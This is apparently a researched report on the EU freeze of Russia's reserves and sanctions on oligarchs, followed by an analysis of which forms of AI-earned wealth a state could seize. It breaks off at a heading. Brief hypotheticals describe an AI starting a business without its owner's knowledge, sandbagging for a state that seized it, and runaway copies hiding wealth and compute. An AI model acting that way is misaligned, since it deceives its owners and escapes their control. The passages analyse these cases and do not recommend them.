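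The EU could afford to leave Russia's reserves unspent. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a debt of €90 billion costs €2.7 billion a year, even if nobody ever repays it. Eurozone governments owe roughly €13.5 trillion, so spending the reserves would eventually have cost as much if it had frightened investors enough to raise the average interest rate on that debt by only 0.02 percentage points. Nobody knows whether investors would have reacted that way.

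### Moscow's judgment against Euroclear

The Russian central bank also sued Euroclear in Moscow. In May 2026 a court there awarded the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about €217 billion, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in July. Euroclear called the claim meritless and denied that the court had jurisdiction. EU law doesn't recognize such judgments, so Russia can't enforce this one in Brussels.

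Russia's central bank can enforce the judgment in Russia, where roughly €17 billion belonging to Euroclear's clients was stuck. Russia had already seized about €3 billion of Euroclear's cash, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Euroclear would compensate its Western clients out of frozen money that belonged to private Russian investors. Those investors lost their capital because of a dispute between governments, while the central bank of the government that started the war still had its full claim.

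### The position in December 2026

The €90 billion turned out to be too little. On 27 August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain asked the EU to look again at the frozen assets. One proposal would move them from Euroclear to a new custodian owned by the EU, which would take Belgium out of the dispute. The commentator Hugo Dixon, the lawyer Lee Buchheit and the former White House official Daleep Singh, who promote the proposal, want Russia to remain the nominal owner but to get the money back only after paying reparations.

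Supporters of moving Russia's frozen reserves to a new custodian cite the United States' transfer of $1.7 billion of Iraqi state assets to an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in March 2003. This is a weak precedent because the United States was at war with Iraq, and the American statute behind the transfer applies during armed hostilities, whereas the EU is not at war with Russia. A new custodian would also do nothing to reassure foreign central banks, which care much more about whether Europe takes reserves than about which European institution takes them.

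Karel Lannoo, who heads a Brussels research institute, suggests leaving the principal alone and issuing bonds against the income, which he puts at about €4 billion a year. The eurozone's rescue fund would guarantee the bonds. This plan would raise more money immediately but would again depend on a long freeze.

In October De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose using the frozen Russian assets themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). On 18 November the Commission instead proposed borrowing another €45 billion for 2027 and using only the interest on the assets to help pay for it. *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that leaders failed to agree after 14 hours of talks. Germany wants every country to share the burden, and Slovakia,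 Hungary and the Czech Republic threaten vetoes. The leaders plan to try again in mid-December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026).

### Sanctions on the oligarchs

Governments freeze an oligarch's property by putting the owner's name on a sanctions list, and they don't have to prove a crime first. In 2022 the EU began to list leading businesspeople in sectors that provide substantial revenue to the Russian government. In 2023 it extended this to any leading businessperson operating in Russia, and to close relatives who benefit from their connection to such a person. Britain lists people who support the Russian government or benefit from it, and running a company in an important industry can be enough to qualify. These tests concern a person's position more than their conduct, so an oligarch may qualify without having commented on Ukraine.

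By March 2023 a group of Western governments had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. By 2025 the EU had frozen about €28 billion of private assets. These figures are less certain than those for the reserves because they include houses, yachts and shares that nobody has sold.

Wealthy people seldom own such assets directly, so the sanctions lists would achieve little without a rule about companies. The United States blocks a company if sanctioned people together own at least half of it. The EU and Britain also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls in some other way. A control test reaches more hidden ownership, but its limits are uncertain. In *Mints*, a 2023 case about a Russian bank, the English Court of Appeal suggested that Vladimir Putin, who is on the British list, might on a literal reading control every company in Russia. The British government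 quickly clarified in guidance that it didn't intend this.

Some owners tried to keep their assets out of reach of sanctions. The day before the EU sanctioned him in March 2022, Andrey Melnichenko, who made his fortune in fertilizer and coal, gave up his interest in the trust that held his companies. His wife replaced him as beneficiary, and the EU sanctioned her three months later. In early February 2022, before the invasion, Roman Abramovich's children became the main beneficiaries of trusts holding at least $4 billion for him, according to leaked documents that *The Guardian* published in 2023. Abramovich's superyachts sailed to Turkey, which had imposed no sanctions.

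### Challenges in court, and other ways off the list

Abramovich asked the EU's General Court to annul his listing and lost in December 2023. The judges relied on his stake in Evraz, a steel company in an industry that pays the Russian government a great deal of tax. The courts ruled against him again in September 2026, and against German Khan, a co-founder of the Alfa banking group, in November. In Britain, Eugene Shvidler, a former associate of Abramovich and a British citizen, took his case to the Supreme Court. The court dismissed it in July 2025 by four votes to one, and the majority gave the government wide latitude in foreign policy.

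Two of Khan's partners at Alfa, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, did better in April 2024. The General Court annulled their listings for the first year of the war because the EU's evidence didn't show that they had supported the war or the officials behind it. They remained under sanctions because the EU had renewed the listings in later decisions, which they had to challenge separately. Hungary's Parliament had similarly gotten around a Constitutional Court ruling by passing its severance tax again.

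Fridman has also started arbitration against Luxembourg for about $16 billion, under the same 1989 treaty that worries Belgium. In 2025 the EU responded to the threat of such claims by barring its courts from enforcing awards over the sanctions. An investor who won could still try to seize Luxembourg's property outside the EU, as the former owners of Yukos do with Russia's property abroad.

Some people have come off the sanctions lists. Alexander Shulgin, a former head of the online retailer Ozon, won in court in 2023 after leaving his job. Britain removed the banker Oleg Tinkov in 2023, and the EU removed Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of the internet company Yandex, in 2024, after both men had condemned the war. In March 2025 the EU dropped four people, including the fertilizer magnate Vyacheslav Kantor, to secure Hungary's vote for the six-monthly renewal of the list. That renewal still requires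 unanimity, because the December 2025 regulation covers only the central bank's assets. An oligarch with the support of one EU government may therefore not need a strong legal case to be removed.

### What governments have taken permanently

Few frozen assets have changed owners. Being on a sanctions list is not a crime, so it is not normally enough for forfeiture. Western prosecutors have relied mostly on evidence that someone broke the sanctions.

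| Country | Asset | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.4 million in an account of the businessman Konstantin Malofeyev | A court ordered forfeiture in 2023, and the money went to Ukraine |
| United States | The yacht *Amadea*, worth about $300 million, which prosecutors linked to Suleiman Kerimov | A court ordered forfeiture in March 2025, and the government put the yacht up for auction |
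| Britain | More than £750,000 in accounts linked to Petr Aven | Forfeited in a settlement |
| Canada | $26 million belonging to a company that Canada links to Abramovich | The government seized it in December 2022 and announced that it would seek forfeiture |
| Canada | An Antonov An-124 cargo plane at Toronto airport | The government seized it in 2023 and asked a court in 2025 to forfeit it |
| Ukraine | An alumina refinery in Mykolaiv that belonged to Oleg Deripaska | A court confiscated it in 2023 |

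The two American forfeitures amount to about 0.5 per cent of the $58 billion. Forfeiting the *Amadea* took almost three years because another Russian businessman, Eduard Khudainatov, claimed to own it. During that time the American government spent hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on the yacht's upkeep. In February 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the task force that had pursued the oligarchs' property.

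In 2022 Canada became the first G7 country to let its courts forfeit property because its owner was under sanctions, without proof of a crime. The small number of attempts since then suggests that the need to prove a crime was only one of the obstacles. A government also has to prove who owns the asset, and it risks a claim for compensation if it gets the owner wrong.

The largest single sum in dispute is the £2.5 billion from Abramovich's sale of Chelsea Football Club in May 2022. The licence for the sale required the proceeds to stay in a frozen British account. Abramovich had promised the money to victims of the war. The British government insisted that it go to humanitarian work in Ukraine, while he wanted it to help all victims, which could include Russians. More than three years later the money was still in the account, and Britain had not confiscated it even though Abramovich had publicly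 given it up. In December 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer issued a licence for the transfer and gave Abramovich 90 days to act or face a lawsuit.

### How rich the oligarchs are now

The Russian edition of *Forbes* counted 123 Russian billionaires in 2021, together worth $606 billion. In the spring of 2022 it counted 88, worth $353 billion. By 2025 there were 146, worth a record $625 billion. American prices had risen by about a fifth since 2021, so their total wealth in real terms was still about 14 per cent lower than before the war.

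Sanctions didn't ruin the oligarchs as a group, although individuals such as Abramovich and Fridman lost the use of a great deal of wealth. Most of the group's wealth was in Russia, where Western orders have no effect. High commodity prices also helped, as did departing Western companies selling their Russian businesses cheaply to local buyers. Since the invasion, the Russian state has seized assets worth many times what Western governments have permanently taken from the oligarchs.

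### Whether other central banks moved their reserves

The EU did not spend the reserves because it feared that other countries would withdraw theirs. Urbain said in November 2026 that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, though her firm has an obvious interest in that argument. Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted in early 2024 that it might sell European bonds if the G7 confiscated Russia's assets, but the Saudi finance ministry denied making threats.

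Gold is the best evidence of an actual shift. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, roughly twice the average of the previous decade, and their purchases remained well above that average in 2025. A country that keeps gold in its own vault doesn't need a foreign custodian. In a 2023 survey by the asset manager Invesco, 68 per cent of central banks said they kept their gold at home, up from 50 per cent in 2020. Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that, over a longer period, countries that came under Western financial sanctions tended to hold more of their reserves in gold, especially when several Western powers had imposed the sanctions together.

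Central banks also had other motives for buying gold. Poland's central bank bought more than any other in 2024, and Poland has no reason to fear Western sanctions. Inflation and the rising gold price would have attracted buyers in any case.

The currency makeup of reserves has changed much less. According to the International Monetary Fund, the euro made up about a fifth of the world's disclosed foreign exchange reserves at the end of both 2021 and 2024, while the dollar's share fell by about one percentage point. China's recorded holdings of US government bonds fell by about a quarter between early 2022 and the end of 2024, but they were already falling before the war. The economist Brad Setser argues that China has moved part of its holdings to custodians outside the United States, including Euroclear in Brussels. If he is right, fear of a freeze was probably not China's main motive, since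 Russian reserves were frozen at Euroclear.

The freeze evidently didn't cause a flight from the euro. The effect of confiscation is harder to judge because the EU never tried it. Reserve managers may have kept their euros because the EU didn't confiscate the principal.

### Two readings of the freeze

One reading of the freeze is that nothing held through a foreign custodian is safe. Central bank reserves had better legal protection than almost any other property, and Russia had nuclear weapons, yet it lost the use of about half its reserves over a weekend. It has not regained access to them by military or legal means.

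The years since then can also be read as evidence that law and self-interest tightly constrain governments. Europe did not seize the money even though Ukraine needed it desperately, Russia had started the war, and the cash was already in a European account. *Russia's Frozen Assets* (2026), from the Italian research institute IAI, records that opponents of seizure hailed the December 2025 outcome as a victory for financial stability and international law. The German Marshall Fund's *Another Freeze* is more critical and blames "legal hedging and national self-interest" for Europe's failure to act.

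Self-interest explains more of the hesitation than law does. All EU governments faced the same international law, but Belgium, which had most of the money, resisted hardest. Luxembourg and France, which also hold Russian reserves, were cautious. The Nordic and Baltic countries and Poland, which had little to lose from a Russian lawsuit, pressed for the loan. Law mattered mainly because it determined who would have to pay if the plan went wrong.

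Freezing the reserves rather than confiscating them also protects Russia less than it seems to. In February 2026 the World Bank estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $588 billion, more than twice the value of the reserves in the EU. If the EU continues to insist that Russia pay for reconstruction before it releases the reserves, Russia would have to pay more than it would get back. Russia may never agree to that, and the freeze could then last for decades while Russia remains the legal owner.

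On whether states can take any lawfully held wealth, the first reading is therefore right about control and the second is right about title. The freeze, however, reached only assets that Russia and its oligarchs had placed with custodians in countries that joined the sanctions, and it worked on the euros because Europe acted together with the United States. Russia could still use its gold in Moscow and its yuan, and oligarchs could still use their yachts in Turkey.

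## Which forms of AI-held wealth a state could most easily take back

How easily a government could take wealth that an AI had earned would depend on how the wealth was held. Western governments froze Russia's euro reserves in 2022 but couldn't reach its gold in Moscow. Similarly, a government could take a bank balance in an afternoon, but it might never get bitcoin whose key it couldn't find. With any asset, the government would first have to establish who owns it.

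### Who holds title for an AI

As of 2026, no AI system holds property in its own name. The closest thing to a rich AI so far is Truth Terminal, a chatbot made by Andy Ayrey. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and other people sent it enough of a new cryptocurrency to make the holding worth more than $1 million. Legally, the coins belong to Ayrey or the organization he set up to look after them.

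Several American states have written this position into law. According to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law bars courts and government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person, Fox News reports. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines from its legal definition of a "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

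A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would bar an AI from owning, controlling or holding title to property of any kind. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, the law would attribute any such assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the AI. The developer, deployer and operator may be three different companies, so a court might still have to choose among them.

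Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that existing law already puts natural persons at the top of every chain of ownership. A Delaware corporation, for example, must have human directors. The limited liability company is a possible exception, because its last member can leave. Under the uniform act on such companies, it dissolves after 90 days without a member, but Fagan notes that this rule may not be mandatory. Foundations are a more familiar exception. The Dutch foundation behind most IKEA shops has no owner, but it has a human board, and a court can give the board orders.

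Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a cow also owns her calf. Fagan tests this rule with an invented company, Parent, Inc., whose AI finds gaps between existing patents. Parent tells the AI to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI sets up its own business and sells medical software based on what it has found. Fagan would apply the rule and give the profits to Parent. The rule makes it easy to identify one owner and gives companies a reason to invest in making such an AI.

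Taking an AI's wealth means taking property from the person, company or trustees who hold it for the AI. These owners can demand compensation and go to court, which the AI can't do. They can also switch the AI off and keep the money, so an AI's hold on its wealth is weaker than a Russian magnate's was. But an owner who lives well on the AI's profits has good reason to defend them. To take wealth from companies that an AI runs but doesn't own, a government would also need a test of control like the one in British and EU sanctions law, and judges have found even that test hard to apply.

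### Five tests

How easily a state can take an asset depends on five questions:

1. Can the state find the asset and connect it with the AI?
2. Does a custodian that obeys the state hold it?
3. Is the asset, or its custodian, within the state's territory?
4. Does the asset keep its value when the state seizes it?
5. Can the state act before the asset moves?

Unlike the other questions, the one about value matters only if the state wants to gain wealth from the seizure. Let g be the chance that the state gets control of an asset, and v the share of the asset's value that survives the seizure. On average, the holder loses a share g of the asset's value and the state gains g × v. A finance ministry wants g × v to be high. A government that wants to reduce an AI's power needs only a high g, because a factory that stands idle after a seizure no longer earns the AI anything.

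### Bank deposits and listed securities

Cyprus showed in 2013 how quickly a government can reach bank deposits. On 16 March, while the banks were closed for the weekend, the government and its European lenders announced a levy of 6.75 per cent on deposits up to €100,000 and 9.9 per cent on anything above. Parliament rejected the levy on 19 March with no votes in favour, and the banks stayed shut until 28 March. The replacement plan spared small savers but took much more from large ones. Customers of Bank of Cyprus had to exchange 47.5 per cent of their balances above €100,000 for shares in the bank. Customers of Laiki, the second-largest bank, lost nearly everything above €100,000.

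Deposits do well on all five tests. A bank knows its customers and needs a licence from the state, and the money is worth as much to the government as to the depositor. But a deposit can leave the country in seconds. Even in Cyprus, some money got out through the two banks' London branches, which stayed open. Italy avoided this problem in July 1992 by taking 0.6 per cent of bank balances as of the day before the decree.

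Listed shares and bonds are nearly as exposed, since their owners hold them through custodians such as Euroclear, which blocked Russia's reserves. A state can also take securities permanently, as the United States did with bonds owned by Iran's central bank. The bank held the bonds, worth about $1.75 billion, through a depository in Luxembourg, which kept them in an account at Citibank in New York. In 2008, American victims of attacks that courts had blamed on Iran persuaded a judge to block the account. Congress passed a law in 2012 that made those particular assets available to the victims, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2016 by six votes to two.

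Iran lost the use of its bonds in 2008 and ownership of them in 2016. The delay mattered to the victims but didn't help Iran. The case also shows that an asset's location depends on the whole chain of custodians. Iran had dealt with a firm in Luxembourg, but the last custodian in the chain was in Manhattan.

### Stablecoins that an issuer can block

A stablecoin is a digital token that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, explains that the program that records who owns the tokens includes a blacklist, which the issuer controls. An address on the list can no longer send the tokens. The issuer can add an address without the holder's password or consent, and without knowing where the holder is.

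The largest test of this power came on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft and that Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that the two companies blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour.

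In all, issuers and others froze about $2.7 billion, or 42 per cent of what the hackers took. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, attributes the theft to North Korea and finds that the attacker still holds about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. The one exception was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose council used its emergency powers to freeze about $19 million of ether.

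Issuers were not always so willing to cooperate. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned a list of addresses, Tether left two of them unblocked. Fortune (2022) reported that the company pointed out it was not American and had received no instruction, and called freezing addresses on its own initiative potentially "reckless". By April 2026 it was working with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and had frozen more than $4.4 billion, according to Tether (2026). That month it froze $344 million at two addresses for the US government. DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* notes that Circle, by contrast, has been criticized for acting too slowly. Stablecoins therefore pass the custodian test only while the issuer is willing or required to cooperate.

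Freezing a token doesn't return it to anyone. A company called Bittok lost $50 million in a 2020 hack, and its USDT is still frozen. CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Tether cited a 20 per cent fee for reissuing the tokens to Bittok's new owner. A government could probably get better terms. But if a state only wants to deprive the holder of the money, the freeze is enough.

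### Bitcoin under a private key

Bitcoin has no custodian if the owner keeps the private key, a secret number that authorizes payments. The coins are easy to see, since every payment appears on a public ledger, but the state has to get the key to take them because no bank or issuer can move them on its orders.

States have often seized bitcoin from people who held the keys themselves. In October 2025 American prosecutors asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to fraud by Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* states that Chen had personally held the keys. The government already had the coins when it announced the case, although Chen was still at large, and it has not explained how it got them. In 2022 federal agents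 took more than 94,000 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex nearly six years earlier. The agents got the keys by decrypting a file in the hacker's online storage account.

With Chen's coins, the American government held 325,292 bitcoin, worth $36 billion, according to FXStreet's *US DOJ confiscates 127,000 Bitcoin, boosts government holdings above $36 billion* (2025). That was about 1.6 per cent of all the bitcoin in existence. The total leaves out any bitcoin the government tried and failed to seize.

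Failed attempts to recover cryptocurrency are harder to count, though a few are public. Prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoin from a convicted fraudster but couldn't spend them, because he served his whole sentence without giving up the password. TRM Labs' *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025) reported that hackers took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that exchanges and issuers had frozen only about 4 per cent of the money.

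A state can threaten a human owner with prison to make them hand over a cryptographic key. That threat doesn't work on an AI, but it may persuade the AI's human owners. However, an AI that makes payments has to access its key from some machine, and the state can seize that machine if it finds it in time.

Bitcoin also holds its value poorly, for reasons unrelated to the seizure. CoinLab listed it at about $59,000 in late 2026, half its price at the time of the Chen case, which made Chen's coins worth about $7.5 billion.

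### Land and data centres

Land is listed in a public register and can't be moved, so a government can always take it, but keeping it productive is harder. From 2000 Zimbabwe's government seized several thousand farms, most of them from white owners. The tobacco harvest fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to about 49 million in 2008. It passed its 2000 level only in 2018, after new, smaller growers had learned the crop and found buyers to finance it.

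Data centres, which run AI models and other software, lose value faster than land. Their chips are worth much less after five or six years, and they earn nothing without electricity, cooling and people who know the system. When the United States shut down the file-sharing company Megaupload in January 2012, the company's files were on 1,103 servers rented from Carpathia, a hosting firm in Virginia. Prosecutors copied the files they wanted and left the rest. Carpathia told the court that keeping the idle servers cost it $9,000 a day.

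Megaupload's owners nevertheless lost their business on the day of the raid. Seizing a data centre might be the most effective measure on the list for stopping an AI from earning. It would raise less revenue than expected, however, unless the government could keep the centre running, perhaps by leaving the staff in place under new owners, as Saudi Arabia did with its oil company.

### Unlisted companies

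A state can take shares in an unlisted company by changing an entry in a register. A Russian court took about ten days to seize Konstantin Strukov's controlling stake in a gold producer. The value of the shares after a seizure depends on what the company owns. A gold mine cannot be moved, but a firm whose value lies in its people can lose that value if they leave.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees and revenue of $9.3 billion when American prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in March 2002. Clients and partners left for its rivals, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Nobody had tried to seize Andersen, but a government that did would have ended up with office leases and lawsuits, because the clients and partners were free to leave.

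A company that uses AI to do its work might hold its value better than Andersen did, because accountants can resign, whereas a new owner can usually keep renting the same model from the same supplier. The company would lose its value if the supplier refused, or if customers had chosen the company for something particular to its AI, such as years of accumulated records that the new owner couldn't use.

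### Patents and software

The state grants patents, so it can easily transfer them or license them to others. During the First World War the US government seized the American property of German companies. In 1919 it sold about 4,500 of their chemical patents to a new body, the Chemical Foundation, for less than $300,000, and the foundation licensed them to American firms. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena later found that American inventors patented about 20 per cent more in the fields where these licences became available.

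The increase took years to appear. American firms had the patents but lacked the experience of German chemists, and after the war the chemical company DuPont hired several of them away from Germany at high salaries. The seizure also covered only American rights, so the German companies could keep using the same inventions at home.

Software is a mixture of the two. The state can take the copyright by decree and any copy it finds, but it can't be sure that no other copies exist.

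### Assets abroad and money already gone

A government that wants property in another country has to ask that country for help. Switzerland froze Ferdinand Marcos's bank accounts in March 1986, weeks after he fell from power in the Philippines. The Philippine government did not receive the money, by then about $680 million, until early 2004, even though Marcos was a dictator with few friends left and Switzerland was cooperating. A government pursuing wealth that its owner had earned lawfully would have a weaker case, and the foreign country might prefer to keep the investment.

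A freeze abroad still deprives the owner of the assets. Ferdinand Marcos's family, for example, never got back the money frozen in Switzerland. For an AI's owners, much would depend on whether the countries holding the assets also feared the AI.

Money that the holder has spent or given away is the hardest to recover. The best recovery on record followed the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment scheme in 2008. A court-appointed trustee sued investors who had taken out more than they put in. The trustee has recovered more than $14 billion of the roughly $17.5 billion investors lost, including about $5 billion from the estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower.

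The trustee succeeded because bankruptcy law lets a court undo payments that a fraudster made with other people's money. A court can't undo a lawful gift or purchase this way. The state can seize a house or a painting bought with the money, but not a successful advertising campaign, such as the $333 million effort against California's billionaire tax, or a politician's gratitude. Yet such spending may do more than any bank balance to protect the wealth that remains.

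### Seizing the AI itself

An AI's most valuable asset may be its ability to earn, which does not appear on a balance sheet. States find this kind of wealth the hardest to take from people. The Soviet Union tried in October 1946, when it put more than 2,000 German weapons specialists and their families on trains to Russia, most of them in a single night. It learned what they knew, gave the rocket engineers little part in its main projects, and sent nearly all of the specialists home during the 1950s. Venezuela lost its foreign oil engineers because they could leave.

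An AI model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, stored in files on machines that somebody owns. A government can order the owner to hand over the files, delete them or stop running the model. In a small-scale example from 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete photographs it had kept improperly and the facial recognition models it had developed from them. Fagan points out that even if an AI on a private server is encrypted, the server's owner can cut the power or remove the drives.

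The state could also run a seized model for its own benefit. An AI with goals of its own might work slowly or withhold important information, as a human expert can. But the state could test the model, retrain it or run a thousand copies of it, none of which it can do with a human expert.

A state would struggle to take back a model's weights once others have copies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single commercial disk. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already downloaded the files. If a government has a 95 per cent chance of securing any one copy, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of securing all 20 copies of a model.

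Fagan considers the extreme case of an AI that nobody can trace to an owner and that pays for its own computing. A state could declare the AI its property, but Fagan thinks this would achieve nothing until someone had secured the AI, and might slow the search by discouraging everyone else from looking. Fagan would instead give the AI to whoever first gains control of it, as the law does with a wild animal, and have governments or charities pay a bounty when owning the AI wouldn't be enough reward for catching it. Bounty hunters might well find more runaway AIs than a ministry could, but bounties work only if someone can overpower the AI, which is harder to assume as AI systems become more capable.

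An AI's know-how can also survive even if the state deletes every copy of the AI, because other companies may have trained models on its output and its customers may have learned its methods. This would help the AI only if those who benefited shared its aims.

A surviving copy of the AI would own nothing, because the state would keep the bank accounts and shares. The copy would need a new person or company to hold title for it, or a wallet that nobody had connected with it. Seizure can therefore take away an AI's wealth while leaving it with the skill that made it rich.

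### The forms ranked

The table starts with the wealth a state could most reliably take. The order is based on a capable government with legal grounds to take the assets, and doesn't account for whether it would want to.

| Form of wealth | Can the state find it? | Obedient custodian? | Within the territory? | Keeps its value? | Can the state act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Land and data centres | Yes | None needed | Yes | Land mostly, machines less | Yes |
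| 2. Bank deposits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without warning |
| 3. Listed securities | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| 4. Shares in unlisted companies | Usually | Company or public register | Yes | Depends on staff, AI and customers | Usually |
| 5. Stablecoins with a blacklist | Usually | Yes, if the issuer cooperates | Reachable through the issuer | Yes, if the issuer reissues them | Often, within an hour |
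| 6. Patents and software | Patents yes, copies not always | Patent office only | Domestic rights only | Partly | Too late for earlier copies |
| 7. Assets abroad | Sometimes | Only under foreign orders | No | Mostly, after years | Often not |
| 8. Bitcoin under a private key | Often | No | Depends on the key | At a volatile price | Only by getting the key first |
| 9. Wealth spent or given away | Sometimes | No | Varies | Rarely | No |

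### A billion-dollar holding

Suppose a company has built up $1 billion through the work of an AI and has since spent or given away $50 million of it. The government decides to take everything it can. The percentages below are illustrative guesses, chosen to fit the ranking.

| Form of wealth | Holding ($m) | Share taken (g) | Value surviving (v) | Holder loses ($m) | State gains ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
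| Land and data centres | 150 | 100% | 70% | 150 | 105 |
| Bank deposits | 100 | 95% | 100% | 95 | 95 |
| Listed securities | 250 | 90% | 100% | 225 | 225 |
| Unlisted company shares | 150 | 90% | 40% | 135 | 54 |
| Stablecoins | 50 | 80% | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| Patents and software | 50 | 50% | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| Assets abroad | 100 | 40% | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Bitcoin | 100 | 30% | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Spent or given away | 50 | 10% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
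| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **745** | **574** |

The holder loses about three-quarters of the wealth, and the state gains somewhat more than half. Bitcoin, assets abroad and money already gone made up only a quarter of the original holding but account for $175 million of the $255 million that escapes. The result therefore depends heavily on the mix of assets. A holder with everything in domestic banks and securities would lose more than nine-tenths.

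If advance warning let the holder move half of the deposits and listed securities abroad before the order, the holder's loss would fall to $655 million and the state's gain to $449 million.

These figures exclude the AI's earning power. If one copy survived and could still earn $200 million a year after costs, it would replace the lost $745 million in less than four years, provided it could find customers, computers and someone willing to hold the money.

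## Whether governments would take wealth from AI holders, and in time

In the billion-dollar example, the government had already decided to take the wealth, and the holder had little time to respond. Real governments would first have to decide that an AI's wealth was worth taking. There is little direct evidence of how they would decide, because no AI has yet become rich enough to alarm anyone. The closest evidence comes from plans for the companies that make AI and from models of what humans and AIs could gain from each other.

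### An owner without a vote

An AI lacks most of the protections that make governments hesitate to seize wealth. It can't vote out politicians who tax it. It also has no nationality, so it can't ask a home government to protest or bring a claim under an investment treaty, as a foreign oil company can. Voters might well approve of a seizure, since Pew Research Center surveys have found that more Americans are concerned than excited about the spread of AI.

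In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein concede that a future government might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights would mean little. They answer that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This should reassure an AI only a little, because developing countries nationalized many foreign companies in the 1970s even though those companies were backed by governments and treaties.

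The same article gives a less comforting example, the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and made them surrender all their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. The king and the nobility could do little about it, because the Church controlled about a third of the economy. Such damage ought to deter a government, but the confiscations continued because the people who ordered them didn't suffer from it.

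For now, an AI's wealth legally belongs to people and companies, who have votes, lawyers and treaty rights. An AI would be an easy target only if it held property in its own name, or if a government could separate its wealth from its human owners' wealth.

### What governments want from AI companies

American politicians have begun to discuss government stakes in the AI industry. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, paying with $8.9 billion of subsidies already awarded. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, was also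 interested. One plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part.

By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), an Engadget article citing the *Financial Times*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full public ownership and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes any government control or ownership of AI, arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for it in the name of safety, jobs or sharing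 the wealth.

Governments could also use emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to contracts for national defence. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to drop certain limits on the military use of its models. Such an order forces a company to work for the government but leaves it with its shares and profits. To seize the company outright, a president would probably need approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorized it.

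Taking a share of AI companies evidently has support in both parties. But a 5 per cent stake leaves the owners with the other 95 per cent, and it could make a larger seizure less likely. Suppose that investors require a return of 5 per cent and see a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the government will seize the whole company. Giving the government 5 per cent of the shares leaves them no worse off if it reduces that chance to about 0.2 per cent. It might well do so, because a government that owns part of a company loses money when the company's value falls.

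### Why one encounter ends in conflict

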